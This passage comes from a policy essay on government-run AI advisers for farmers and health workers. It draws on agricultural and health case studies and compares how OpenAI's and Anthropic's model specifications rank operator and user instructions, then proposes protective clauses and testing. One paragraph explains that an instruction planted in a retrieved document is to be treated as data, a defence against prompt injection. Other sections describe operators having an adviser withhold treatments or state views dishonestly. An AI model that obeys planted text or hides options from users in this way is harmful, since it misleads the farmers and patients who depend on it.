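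*Green Revolution in Sub-Saharan Africa* (Dawson, Martin and Sikor, 2016) reports a different account from eight villages in the mountainous west. The researchers asked a small group in each village what people there need for a good life, then interviewed 165 randomly chosen households between October 2011 and June 2012. The great majority said life had got worse over the previous ten years, although security, schools and health services had improved. About 45% had fewer livestock than before, 37% had stopped selling food crops, and 39% went without food on at least one day a month. One villager explained that people used to plant beans and cassava together and eat the beans while the cassava ripened. With a single crop, they went hungry once the beans ran out.

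The programme reached these villages only from 2010, so it can't explain ten years of decline. Food prices and health insurance charges also rose, and Dawson and colleagues had no comparison group. The official figures could also be correct, because a family that sells its land and lives on wages may consume more but be much more exposed to a jump in potato prices.

Dawson and colleagues also found that a fairly well-off minority could afford fertiliser and loans and did well, sometimes by buying land from neighbours who couldn't. The programme may have passed Raz's test for that minority but probably failed it for most of the others, and a national average would not have shown the difference.

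### Fertiliser and party membership in Ethiopia

The goal a state announces may not be its real one. Ethiopia built the largest agricultural extension programme in Africa. Berhanu and Poulton (2014), in *The Political Economy of Agricultural Extension Policy in Ethiopia*, argue that the country's leaders wanted both economic growth and political control, and that these aims were in tension.

Human Rights Watch's *Development without Freedom* (2010) describes what this meant for some farmers. In the second half of 2009, its researchers interviewed more than 200 people from 27 districts in three regions, and in the cities. They reported that local officials had denied opposition supporters seed, fertiliser, credit and food aid. Some officials offered to forgive hungry opposition members who wrote a letter regretting their politics. The prime minister, Meles Zenawi, denied any such policy, but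 civil servants contradicted him. The interviews can't show how common the practice was, partly because many people were too afraid to talk. When officials learned that one researcher was meeting farmers in Tigray, they detained the farmers and deported the researcher.

This history shows that a farm service can be used to reward political supporters while its official purpose stays the same. A chatbot would make that easier if officials could link a farmer's questions to her subsidy record and her politics. But the ruling coalition dissolved in 2019, so the history is not evidence about the advisers now being tested in Ethiopia.

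### Sri Lanka's fertiliser ban

Sri Lanka's president, Gotabaya Rajapaksa, announced a ban on imported agrochemicals on 22 April 2021, and it became law two weeks later. The stated aim was to protect public health, especially from a kidney disease of unknown cause that affects farming districts. The country was also running out of foreign currency and spending about $400 million a year on imported fertiliser. As recently as September 2020, the agriculture minister had planned to increase the use of organic fertiliser gradually over three years.

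Ghose, Fraga and Fernandes (2023), in *Fertilizer Import Bans, Agricultural Exports, and Welfare*, measured the ban's effects with customs records and satellite estimates of rice yields. Fertiliser imports fell by 99% within four months. Rice yields in the main season fell by 32%, although farmers planted as much land as before. In the researchers' economic model, the ban cut fertiliser imports by $11.5 million and farm exports by $137.7 million, or about twelve dollars of lost exports for every dollar saved on imports. The typical farmer in the model lost the equivalent of 4% to 8% of her income. These model figures are less certain than the fall in yields, because the researchers matched them to a rise in fertiliser prices between 2019 and 2022, when prices were also rising worldwide.

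Officials could have found out beforehand that there wasn't enough organic fertiliser. Drechsel, Madhuwanthi and colleagues (2025), in *On the feasibility of an agricultural revolution*, estimate that rice alone needs 66,000 to 89,000 tonnes of nitrogen a year, while all the country's cattle and buffalo manure contains about 40,000. Local sources could not supply both rice and the plantation crops in any of their scenarios. Importing organic fertiliser would have cost more foreign currency than the chemicals did.

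In August 2021, Weerahewa, Senaratne and Babu warned of lower yields, more rural poverty and a bigger bill for imported food in *Reforming Fertilizer Import Policies for Sustainable Intensification of Agricultural Systems*. Drechsel and colleagues cite a study that found 78% of the opposition to the ban in private newspapers and 22% in government ones. A chatbot limited to ministry documents that summer would probably have told rice farmers how to make compost without warning them that their harvest might fall by a third.

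After protests and reports of poor harvests, the government lifted the ban in November. Andhra Pradesh, where farmers can still buy fertiliser, has expanded its natural farming programme over ten years, so the episode doesn't show that natural farming fails.

### Contraceptive targets

In 2012 governments and donors set a goal of 120 million more women using modern contraception by 2020. *I was obligated to accept* (Senderowicz, 2019) describes how such goals can affect clinics. The study took place in 2017 in an African country with a widely praised programme, and draws on interviews with 49 women and three health administrators. Senderowicz doesn't name the country, to protect its funding.

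The administrators explained that national targets became district targets and then clinic quotas, with small prizes such as T-shirts for staff who met them. Some clinic registers had nowhere to record that a woman had listened to the advice and declined. Women described nurses who recommended the five-year implant regardless of what the patient wanted. A nurse told one woman that after a caesarean she had to use the injection for four or five years, which no medical guideline supports. Another woman blamed her implant for her headaches, but staff refused to remove it because two months of the five years remained. Some women skipped their check-up after giving birth to avoid the pressure. Only one of the 49 reported the opposite problem, that a health worker had refused to give her contraception she wanted.

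Senderowicz chose the women for variety, so these accounts don't show how common such pressure is, but it isn't confined to one country. According to *‘When they force a woman, it’s to save her life’*, a 2022 study in Senegal found that nearly a third of implant users couldn't get theirs removed at the first attempt. Contraception saves lives, and many of the nurses probably meant well. One woman said staff were right to refuse her because health workers know better. But a target that counts only acceptances gives staff no credit when a woman makes an informed decision to decline. The developers of a health chatbot could repeat this mistake if their dashboard counted only the women who take up a method.

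### When governments did know better

Scholars write more about spectacular failures than about programmes that worked, so these four cases can't show how often planners are wrong. Some state campaigns have done more good than any amount of individual advice could. Smallpox killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century, and vaccination had ended it by 1980. The World Health Organization estimated in 2024 that vaccines had saved 154 million lives over 50 years. India, which once had more polio than any other country, recorded its last case of the wild virus in 2011. But in the last years of the smallpox campaign, some teams in India and Bangladesh vaccinated people by force.

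Governments have also been right about pesticides. In 1986 Indonesia banned 57 insecticide products from rice fields because they were killing the spiders and other predators that ate the brown planthopper, the crop's worst pest. It also ended insecticide subsidies and later taught farmers to count the insects before deciding whether to spray. Insecticide use fell sharply and rice harvests kept growing. Sri Lanka banned the most poisonous pesticides in stages from the 1980s. Its suicide rate fell by about 70% between 1995 and 2015, and researchers found no loss of yields after the earlier bans.

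In these cases officials had good evidence about a particular danger and left people a workable alternative. A Sri Lankan farmer who could no longer buy one insecticide could buy a less deadly one. In 2021, by contrast, the government took away nearly all the chemical fertiliser before it had a replacement.

### What a government may say about natural farming

A government such as Andhra Pradesh's may have its adviser recommend natural farming on any of the three grounds, but each sets conditions. If the reason is harm to others, the adviser should be able to name the harm, such as insecticide in a stream that people drink from. Officials should also count the harm from leaving pests untreated, since armyworm that survives in one field will spread to the next. If the reason is the farmer's own good, officials need evidence about farmers like her, including how much output they may lose in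 the first few years. If the reason is a democratic mandate, the adviser can say that this is the government's policy and explain it. The mandate here is better than most because governments of two rival parties have backed the programme, although nobody has voted on what material the adviser should draw on.

None of the three grounds justifies hiding lawful treatments. If an insecticide is dangerous enough to other people, the state can ban it or restrict where farmers use it, and the same rule will apply to everyone. Leaving it out of the adviser amounts to a ban that affects only the farmers who trust the government's app. Like the ten farmers who stopped pumping, they may be worse off while their neighbours carry on as before.

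An adviser that described insecticides and their dangers and then recommended traps would give a farmer a more balanced picture than one that left insecticides out. The best defence of leaving them out is that farmers already hear plenty about them from the people who sell them, so a service that covers only traps and neem restores some balance. But a farmer who is going to spray anyway needs to know the right dose and how long to wait before harvest, and if the state won't tell her, she will have to ask the dealer.

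Hiding the alternatives also undermines the democratic argument. Elections help people correct bad policies only if they can see the harm those policies do. A farmer who loses her chillies without learning that a spray might have saved them will blame the caterpillars and have no reason to complain to her representative. Raz also thinks people must be able to form reliable beliefs about whether an authority is legitimate. Placani criticises this condition as part of his theory in *Joseph Raz’s Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, but it seems sensible for a chatbot, because a farmer can't tell whether the state's advice is better than her own judgement if she never hears about the other treatments.

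### Governments that nobody can vote out

In a state without free elections, the democratic argument fails, but the other two still hold. Cholera spreads the same way under a dictator, and an authoritarian government carried out Indonesia's 1986 reform. By Raz's test, such a state could have authority on a few matters but not on the rest.

Helping people act on their own reasons may not be enough to give a state legitimate authority over them. In a case adapted from the philosopher Bernard Williams, the Nazis ask George, who opposes them, to run a chemical weapons factory. He accepts because he knows he would run it badly and so slow production. Taking their orders therefore helps him act on his own reasons, but it would be perverse to conclude that they have legitimate authority over him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one reply, that legitimate authority can exist only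 within a minimally just system, except in limited areas such as traffic rules. A list of poisonous pesticides could be another exception, but a crop quota that the state enforces by taking people's land could not.

Elections can shorten terrible policies, though they don't prevent them. During India's Emergency of 1975 to 1977, when the government suspended civil liberties and postponed elections, health workers sterilised more than eight million people in a single year, many of them under pressure. Voters removed the government at the next election. Mistakes are likely to last longer under an unelected government, so a builder working for one has more reason to insist on outside evidence and to keep users' names from officials.

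Such an adviser would serve people poorly if it pretended that the state's rules don't exist. Suppose a farmer in western Rwanda asks whether to plant sweet potatoes on land that officials have assigned to maize. She needs to know that she could be fined or lose the land, and that sweet potatoes might feed her family better. She should also hear that officials chose maize for the whole area, based on soil and climate data and their view of what the national economy needs, so the order may not suit her field.

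## Writing the order of interests into a model specification

An adviser can warn the Rwandan farmer that the official crop may not suit her field only if its instructions allow it. Her government may write some of those instructions, but the company that trained the model has usually set limits on them first. Companies publish these limits in model specifications, which state how a model should behave, including whose instructions it follows and whose interests it weighs. Two of the most detailed are OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. The operators in their examples are mostly businesses, such as shops and airlines, so applying these documents to a ministry takes some interpretation.

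### Who can overrule whom

Four kinds of text shape an adviser's answer.

| Text | Who writes it | When it takes effect | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model specification | The model company | During training, before the service exists | Set limits that nobody else can remove, and defaults that others can change |
| System prompt | The operator, often on a ministry's behalf | Before every conversation | Narrow the topics, set the tone, add goals |
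| Retrieved passages | Whoever approves the knowledge base | After each question | Supply facts |
| Request | The user | During the conversation | Ask for anything the other layers allow |

OpenAI (2025) gives every instruction one of five levels of authority, from highest to lowest: root, system, developer, user and guideline. Nobody can change a root rule during a conversation, and only OpenAI can write at the system level. "Developer" is OpenAI's word for an operator, so a ministry's system prompt has developer authority and outranks anything the farmer types. OpenAI also sets its own defaults at the lower levels. An operator or user can override a user-level default with an explicit instruction, while even hints from the context can override a guideline.

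Retrieved passages have no authority to instruct the model. If a circular in the knowledge base contains the sentence "Never mention insecticides", the model should treat it as a fact about the ministry, not as an order. Anthropic has a similar rule. Such a rule protects users from instructions planted in a document, but it does nothing about the restriction in Andhra Pradesh, which works by leaving passages out and so gives the model no instruction to weigh or refuse.

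The model probably learned in training that insecticides kill caterpillars, but it may not mention them if the system prompt limits it to the passages. This limit is an ordinary safety measure, but it can hide a treatment when the library is one-sided.

### Anthropic: acting for someone or weighing her interests

In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith distinguish the people Claude acts for from the people whose interests it only takes into account. Claude acts for its "principals", who are Anthropic, operators and users, and gives weight to their instructions. It should still care about everyone else. In a negotiation, for example, it should be honest and considerate towards the other side without arguing that side's case.

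In a farming service, this makes the farmer a principal. The neighbour whose stream her spray might reach is a third party. A ministry that writes the system prompt is an operator, and so also a principal. If a non-profit writes the prompt, the ministry's wishes count only as far as the non-profit passes them on. A ministry gets no extra trust for being part of the government, because a party's status depends on its role in the conversation.

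The distinction between users and third parties works badly for frontline workers. When an ASHA asks about a patient, the ASHA is the user and the patient is a third party, even though the patient will take the tablets. A specification for state-commissioned AI advisers should require the adviser to act for the patient or farmer, whoever types the question.

Claude should treat an operator roughly as an employee treats a fairly trusted manager. It can follow an odd instruction without being told the reason if a legitimate business might plausibly have one. Askell and Carlsmith's example is an airline that tells Claude not to discuss the weather, presumably so that customers don't take its remarks as a forecast of delays. The more harm an instruction could do, the less benefit of the doubt the operator gets. A ministry's instruction to recommend natural pest control would easily pass this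 test.

Operators may restrict topics, change defaults and give Claude a persona, but they may not turn it against the people it is talking to. If an operator's goals conflict with a user's, Claude should normally side with the operator. The exceptions include deceiving users, withholding information in ways that damage their interests, and keeping them from help they urgently need. Whatever the operator says, Claude should by default:

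- tell users what it can't help with, even if it can't say why, so that they can look elsewhere;
- give basic safety information or refer people to emergency services when a life is at risk;
- never manipulate users against their own interests;
- never deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks;
- refuse to help with clearly illegal acts against users, such as collecting their data without authorisation;
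- treat users with basic dignity.

Under these rules, an adviser may say that it can't discuss insecticides, but it probably isn't allowed to imply that traps are the only treatment while the farmer's crop is failing. To avoid implying this, the model would have to work out that the crop is in danger, that an insecticide might save it, and that the passages omit insecticides because of policy. Askell and Carlsmith also ask Claude to be "willing" to tell users what it can't help with. It's unclear whether this means Claude should volunteer the information, which matters because a farmer who has never heard of the missing treatment won't ask about it.

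The constitution covers Anthropic's mainline, general-access models. Anthropic also makes some specialised models that don't fully fit it, so a ministry buying a custom model should ask which rules apply.

### OpenAI: how much an operator can switch off

OpenAI has revised its Spec several times since the October 2025 version described here. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, dated 29 October 2026, introduces a version organised around values such as faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI still sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new text similar to the old in philosophy and practice. The general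 structure has therefore probably survived, though particular clauses may have changed.

In the 2025 version, honesty and objectivity are user-level defaults, so an operator can explicitly override them. In one example, a developer tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action. When a user asks whether it believes in affirmative action, the model says no and gives reasons. OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know the developer has changed the default. A ministry could likewise order its adviser never to mention insecticides, and the model should generally comply. OpenAI's separate usage policies prohibit some kinds of deception, so OpenAI could still act against the ministry's account.

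The wording of the instruction matters. "Promote natural farming" doesn't explicitly override the requirement to be honest, so a farmer who asks whether an insecticide would work should still get a truthful answer. OpenAI also wants the model to mention a restriction when silence would mislead someone. If a developer allows only metric units and a user asks for the distance to the sun in miles, the model should say that it can't answer in miles and then give kilometres. By the same logic, an adviser that can't cover insecticides should say so and then describe insect traps. But the operator can remove this protection by marking the instruction confidential.

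OpenAI gives operators this latitude partly because it expects those with overly restrictive rules to lose out in an open market. That expectation is reasonable for a recipe app, but a farmer can't switch to a competing agriculture ministry, and her most likely alternative source of advice is a pesticide dealer.

The 2025 text also treats laws and policies differently. If local law requires the model to leave out information, each affected answer must state what kind is missing and why. The model would tell a farmer that information was missing if her state banned insecticides, but might not if the state only discouraged them.

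### National versions and open-weight models

OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) sets out what the company will and won't change for governments. OpenAI is testing a version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia that draws on the local curriculum. The company's "red lines" apply to every deployment, including those made with governments. They prohibit, among other things, mass surveillance, large-scale manipulation and the undermining of human autonomy. A farmer might argue that a national adviser that hides lawful treatments undermines her autonomy, but OpenAI hasn't said whether it would agree.

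The more specific promises cover only OpenAI's own consumer products, such as ChatGPT. In these products, localisation may affect language or tone but not the substance or balance of facts, and people should have easy access to safety-critical information. OpenAI encourages other developers to follow these principles but doesn't require it, reasoning that people can always turn to its own products for a transparent experience. That option doesn't help a farmer who reaches her state's adviser by calling 155261 from a basic phone.

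Even for consumer products, a government may want more than a change of tone. eWeek's *OpenAI Looks to Localize ChatGPT for UAE Market* relays a report by the news site Semafor about a planned version for the United Arab Emirates that would use the local dialect and follow Emirati law. One person involved told Semafor that it should "project a political line consistent with the monarchy’s". If OpenAI offered this version directly to consumers, that aim would be hard to reconcile with its promise about the balance of facts. But the claim about a political line comes from one unnamed person, and OpenAI plans to keep the standard ChatGPT available in the country.

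A government can avoid such negotiations by using an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe two that the company released in August 2025 for teams that want to run and customise models on their own infrastructure. A health ministry has good reasons to choose one, since patients' questions can stay in the country, engineers can train the model further in local languages, and a small model can run on a nurse's own device.

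A downloaded model keeps the habits it learned in training, but the state now controls every layer. The state can write the instructions that would normally come only from the model company, and it can retrain the model on thousands of answers that never mention insecticides. No company sees the conversations or can suspend the account, so users' protections depend entirely on the state's own laws, contracts and auditors. A national court may protect a farmer better than a company in California would, but somebody has to write the protections down.

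### Three designs for the same question

A specification could rank the interests in at least three ways.

- *State policy first.* The adviser follows government policy wherever the law allows, and helps the user within it.
- *User first.* The adviser recommends what the user would choose if she were well informed, within the law and without serious harm to others. Government policy is one of the facts she may want to know.
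- *Open public policy with minimum user protections.* The state may choose what to recommend first and argue for it. The adviser must say that this is policy, and the state can't switch off certain duties to the user.

Suppose a farmer in a state that promotes natural farming finds armyworm in half an acre of knee-high maize. She has 300 rupees, and her mother puts ash in the leaf funnels. She asks what to spray. The best answer depends on how bad the attack is, as these invented figures in rupees illustrate.

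| Treatment | Cost | Maize saved, light attack | Maize saved, heavy attack | Net gain, light | Net gain, heavy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picking off caterpillars, and ash | 0 | 200 | 1,000 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Picking, and neem spray | 150 | 250 | 1,400 | 100 | 1,250 |
| Registered insecticide | 700 | 300 | 2,500 | −400 | 1,800 |

The figures leave out her time and the interest on any loan. With state policy first, the adviser might reply:

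> Pick off the caterpillars and crush any eggs. In the evening, spray neem extract into the funnels, and repeat after a week. Put up perches so that birds can eat the caterpillars. Natural farming protects your soil and keeps your costs low.

This answer is short, affordable and fairly safe, and it serves the government's programme. In a light attack, she would be 100 rupees worse off than if she had bought nothing. In a heavy one, she would earn 550 rupees less than with the insecticide, and wouldn't know that she had a choice. The answer also doesn't address the ash, so she doesn't find out whether to keep using it.

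An adviser that puts the user first would start with how severe the infestation is. A common rule of thumb is to treat young maize once about one plant in five is infested.

> Check 50 plants across the field. If fewer than ten have fresh damage, buy nothing, pick off the caterpillars and keep using the ash. Some farmers find ash useful, though there is little good evidence on it. If ten or more have damage, a registered insecticide will probably save more than the 700 rupees or so it costs, but you would have to borrow 400. Neem is the next best choice and costs 150. I can give you the dose and safety steps for either.

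She gets the advice most likely to leave her better off, including the option of spending nothing. But the answer omits the government's reason for discouraging insecticides, which might matter to her if her children drink from the stream. If thousands of farmers followed similar advice, the state could miss its target for cleaner water, and it might stop paying for the service.

With open public policy, the answer could be:

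> The state government recommends natural farming, mainly to keep pesticides out of streams. It advises picking off the caterpillars and spraying neem, which costs about 150 rupees. Insecticides are also legal here. An insecticide would probably save more maize in a heavy attack, but it costs about 700 rupees, so you would have to borrow. I suggest checking 50 plants across the field. If fewer than ten have fresh damage, you can wait to buy anything, pick off the caterpillars you find, and try the ash on a few rows to see whether it helps. If ten or more have fresh damage, I suggest choosing neem or an insecticide today. I can give you the dose and safety steps for either, or connect you to an extension officer.

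The government makes its case first, and the farmer learns what it prefers and why. Some farmers who would otherwise have used neem will buy an insecticide, so the ministry loses some of its influence. The answer also takes nearly a minute to read aloud. A farmer who hangs up after two sentences hears only the government's recommendation, though she at least knows whose it is. A phone service could shorten the answer by asking her to count the damaged plants first and then giving only the advice that applies.

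On balance, the open design suits this question best. The state keeps its legitimate influence over the recommendation but can't hide the alternatives. For many health questions, such as how to treat a child's diarrhoea, this design would give the same answer as one that puts the user first, because the state and the parent want the same thing. OpenAI's 2025 rules would let an operator build any of the three designs. Anthropic's rules come closest to the open design, since they let an operator narrow what Claude does but not use it against the user.

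### Seven sample clauses

These clauses are addressed to the adviser. Each has drawbacks that a drafter would need to deal with.

> If government policy keeps a treatment or topic out of your answers, say so in every answer it affects. Name what is missing, give the reason and say who can help.

To keep farmers listening, the notice should be one sentence long and appear only where it matters. The harder problem is that a model searching a restricted library can't detect what the library lacks, so the operator would have to list the exclusions in the system prompt. The operator should not be allowed to mark that list confidential.

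> When a user asks how to treat a problem, name each kind of lawful treatment that could reasonably help. You may put the government's choice first and explain why.

"Lawful" is a low standard, because some countries still permit pesticides that regularly poison farm workers. A ministry should be able to leave out a particular product on published safety grounds, but not a whole class of products because it prefers a different class. Officials may also complain that naming insecticides advertises them, and it probably does a little, but dealers already advertise them.

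> Give the likely cost of what you recommend, including travel and lost wages. If the user may not be able to afford it, offer a cheaper option and say what she would give up.

An adviser that knows a patient is poor might steer her towards worse care. If a woman says she has no bus fare, for example, it might never mention the hospital. It should therefore name the best treatment before it discusses money. Prices also change quickly, so it should give a range and the date of its information.

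> If a user mentions a local remedy, tell her whether there is good evidence that it helps or harms, or too little evidence to say. For a crop, you may suggest a cheap trial on a few plants. If her experience conflicts with the documents, ask about it and report the conflict to an expert.

Agronomists could fairly object that a trial on a few rows proves little, since pests attack some parts of a field more than others. Waiting for the result may also give the caterpillars time to burrow deep into the plant, where sprays don't reach them. The adviser should suggest a trial only when a delay would do little harm. The clause doesn't allow trials on patients, because they can't limit the risk to a small part of themselves as a farmer can limit it to a few rows.

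> If a life may be in danger, give the urgent step first, whatever your other instructions say. Don't lower the urgency because the user plays down the problem. Help her arrange the journey.

Anthropic already has a similar rule for emergency referrals, and OpenAI has a root-level rule that the model should try to prevent imminent harm. In farming, the clause would apply to someone who feels sick after spraying. It would cause false alarms, which clinicians could limit by publishing the danger signs that trigger the clause, so that others can challenge the list.

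> Ask only for details that you need for the answer. Before a user tells you something sensitive, explain who can read it.

The model can't guarantee this, because it doesn't control the logs. If the operator gives it false information, it will falsely reassure the user. The contract therefore needs a matching promise that conversations won't reach the police, benefits officers or employers. Counts of symptoms by district would usually be enough for health officials, who may object that they need to detect outbreaks.

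> If you can't answer safely, say so, pass the question to a person and give the expected wait. Tell the user what she can do in the meantime.

This clause requires staff to answer the questions the adviser refers. If one extension officer serves 5,000 farmers, each farmer asks ten questions a year, and the adviser refers one in 20, the officer will get 2,500 questions a year, or about ten every working day, on top of field visits. Unless the state pays for that time, referrals will pile up as they did with ASHABot.

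The clauses on disclosure, lawful alternatives, emergencies and privacy should be minimum user protections that the state can't switch off. Users can't protect themselves against a breach they can't see, and they may have no time to check in an emergency. The clauses on cost, local practice and referral work better as defaults, because a clinic where treatment and transport are free doesn't need to ask every patient about money.

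Model companies could add the minimum protections to their own specifications, at a level operators can't override. Governments might reasonably resent a foreign company deciding what they may tell their citizens. OpenAI writes in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that it doesn't want to end up adjudicating morality on a broad scale. But these protections leave the choice of policy to the government and require only that it be open about it. A national law would have more democratic authority and also cover open-weight models. Company rules would still be useful where no such law exists.

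### Drafting the clauses with users

Companies have begun to ask the public what rules AI models should follow. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, had about 1,000 Americans propose rules for a chatbot and vote on them. About half of the public's rules overlapped with Anthropic's own, and the public put more emphasis on objectivity. Anthropic then trained a model on the public's rules. It was about as capable as a model trained on the company's rules and showed less social bias in a standard test.

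In February 2025, OpenAI described pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules. It cautioned that the studies did not yet represent a broad range of perspectives. That September, it used public input to revise parts of the Spec, including the wording on when a model may keep its instructions confidential. These experiments show that ordinary people can contribute to model rules. But the company decided what to do with the contributions both times, and neither experiment shows what a Bhojpuri-speaking farmer would want from an adviser.

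Researchers could play farmers recordings of the three armyworm answers, since few farmers would want to debate levels of authority. They could choose 300 farmers at random from household lists, to include people without phones, and vary the order of the answers at random. The farmers would say which answer they preferred, then learn what each had left out and choose again. If many switched away from the state-first answer, that would suggest that they valued knowing about the alternatives. The researchers would have to describe the omissions neutrally.

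For the rest of the process, a drafting panel could start from the safeguards that practitioners proposed at the International Food Policy Research Institute's April 2025 meeting, such as rotating the overseers. The panel should also publish a reason for each suggestion it rejects, because otherwise a ministry could consult everyone and still keep its original draft.

### Testing, contracts and complaints

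Writing a rule into the specification doesn't guarantee that the model will follow it. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes tests of how well OpenAI's models follow the Spec, and OpenAI acknowledges that they don't yet follow it fully. These tests cover only the model, so a ministry also has to test the finished service, where the translation, the search or the menus may be at fault.

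Some of the clauses are easy to test. For the clause on lawful alternatives, agronomists with no tie to the ministry could list the legal treatments for 50 common problems, and testers could count how many kinds of treatment the adviser names. Testers could also ask the same question while posing as a farmer in the next state and compare the answers. For the clause on emergencies, they could describe a danger sign and then play it down.

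The number of tests determines how rare a fault they can find. If the adviser breaks a clause in a share *p* of conversations, the chance that *n* independent tests all miss the fault is

$$(1 - p)^n$$

Testers need 59 tests to have a 95% chance of catching a fault that occurs in 5% of conversations, and 299 for a fault that occurs in 1%. In a service that answers 20,000 questions a day, the rarer fault would still occur 200 times a day, so testers should run thousands of tests on the emergency clause.

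Testers also need to repeat the tests, because the model can change without any decision by the ministry. In May 2026, for example, OpenAI altered the style of a model that developers were already using. It also published at least five versions of its Model Spec between September 2025 and October 2026, so a contract that requires a builder to follow it should specify which version.

The contract between the ministry and the builder could turn the clauses into obligations. It might require them to:

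- publish the policy instructions in the system prompt, the list of approved documents and the list of exclusions;
- record who asked for each change to these, and give public notice before it takes effect;
- rerun the tests whenever the model, prompt or knowledge base changes;
- let an independent auditor read a sample of conversations with the names removed;
- allow the builder to refuse an instruction that breaks a minimum protection, without losing its payment;
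- avoid paying the builder according to how many users adopt a recommended practice.

A ministry could ignore a contract that only it and its builder can enforce. Donors could make their money conditional on the audits, and a law could give users the right to sue. The model company can suspend an operator that breaks its usage policies, but that would also cut off every farmer and patient who relies on the service. Suspension makes sense only when the adviser is doing more harm than good.

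A farmer whose maize dies after she follows the recommended dose knows that something went wrong, and she should be able to report it by voice, in her own language, to a body outside the ministry. Complaints won't reveal what the advice left out, so auditors have to look for omissions.

A chatbot service can correct wrong advice more directly than a leaflet or a radio programme can. If it keeps phone numbers separately from the conversations and links the two only to correct an error, it can message everyone who received the wrong dose, perhaps before they spray.
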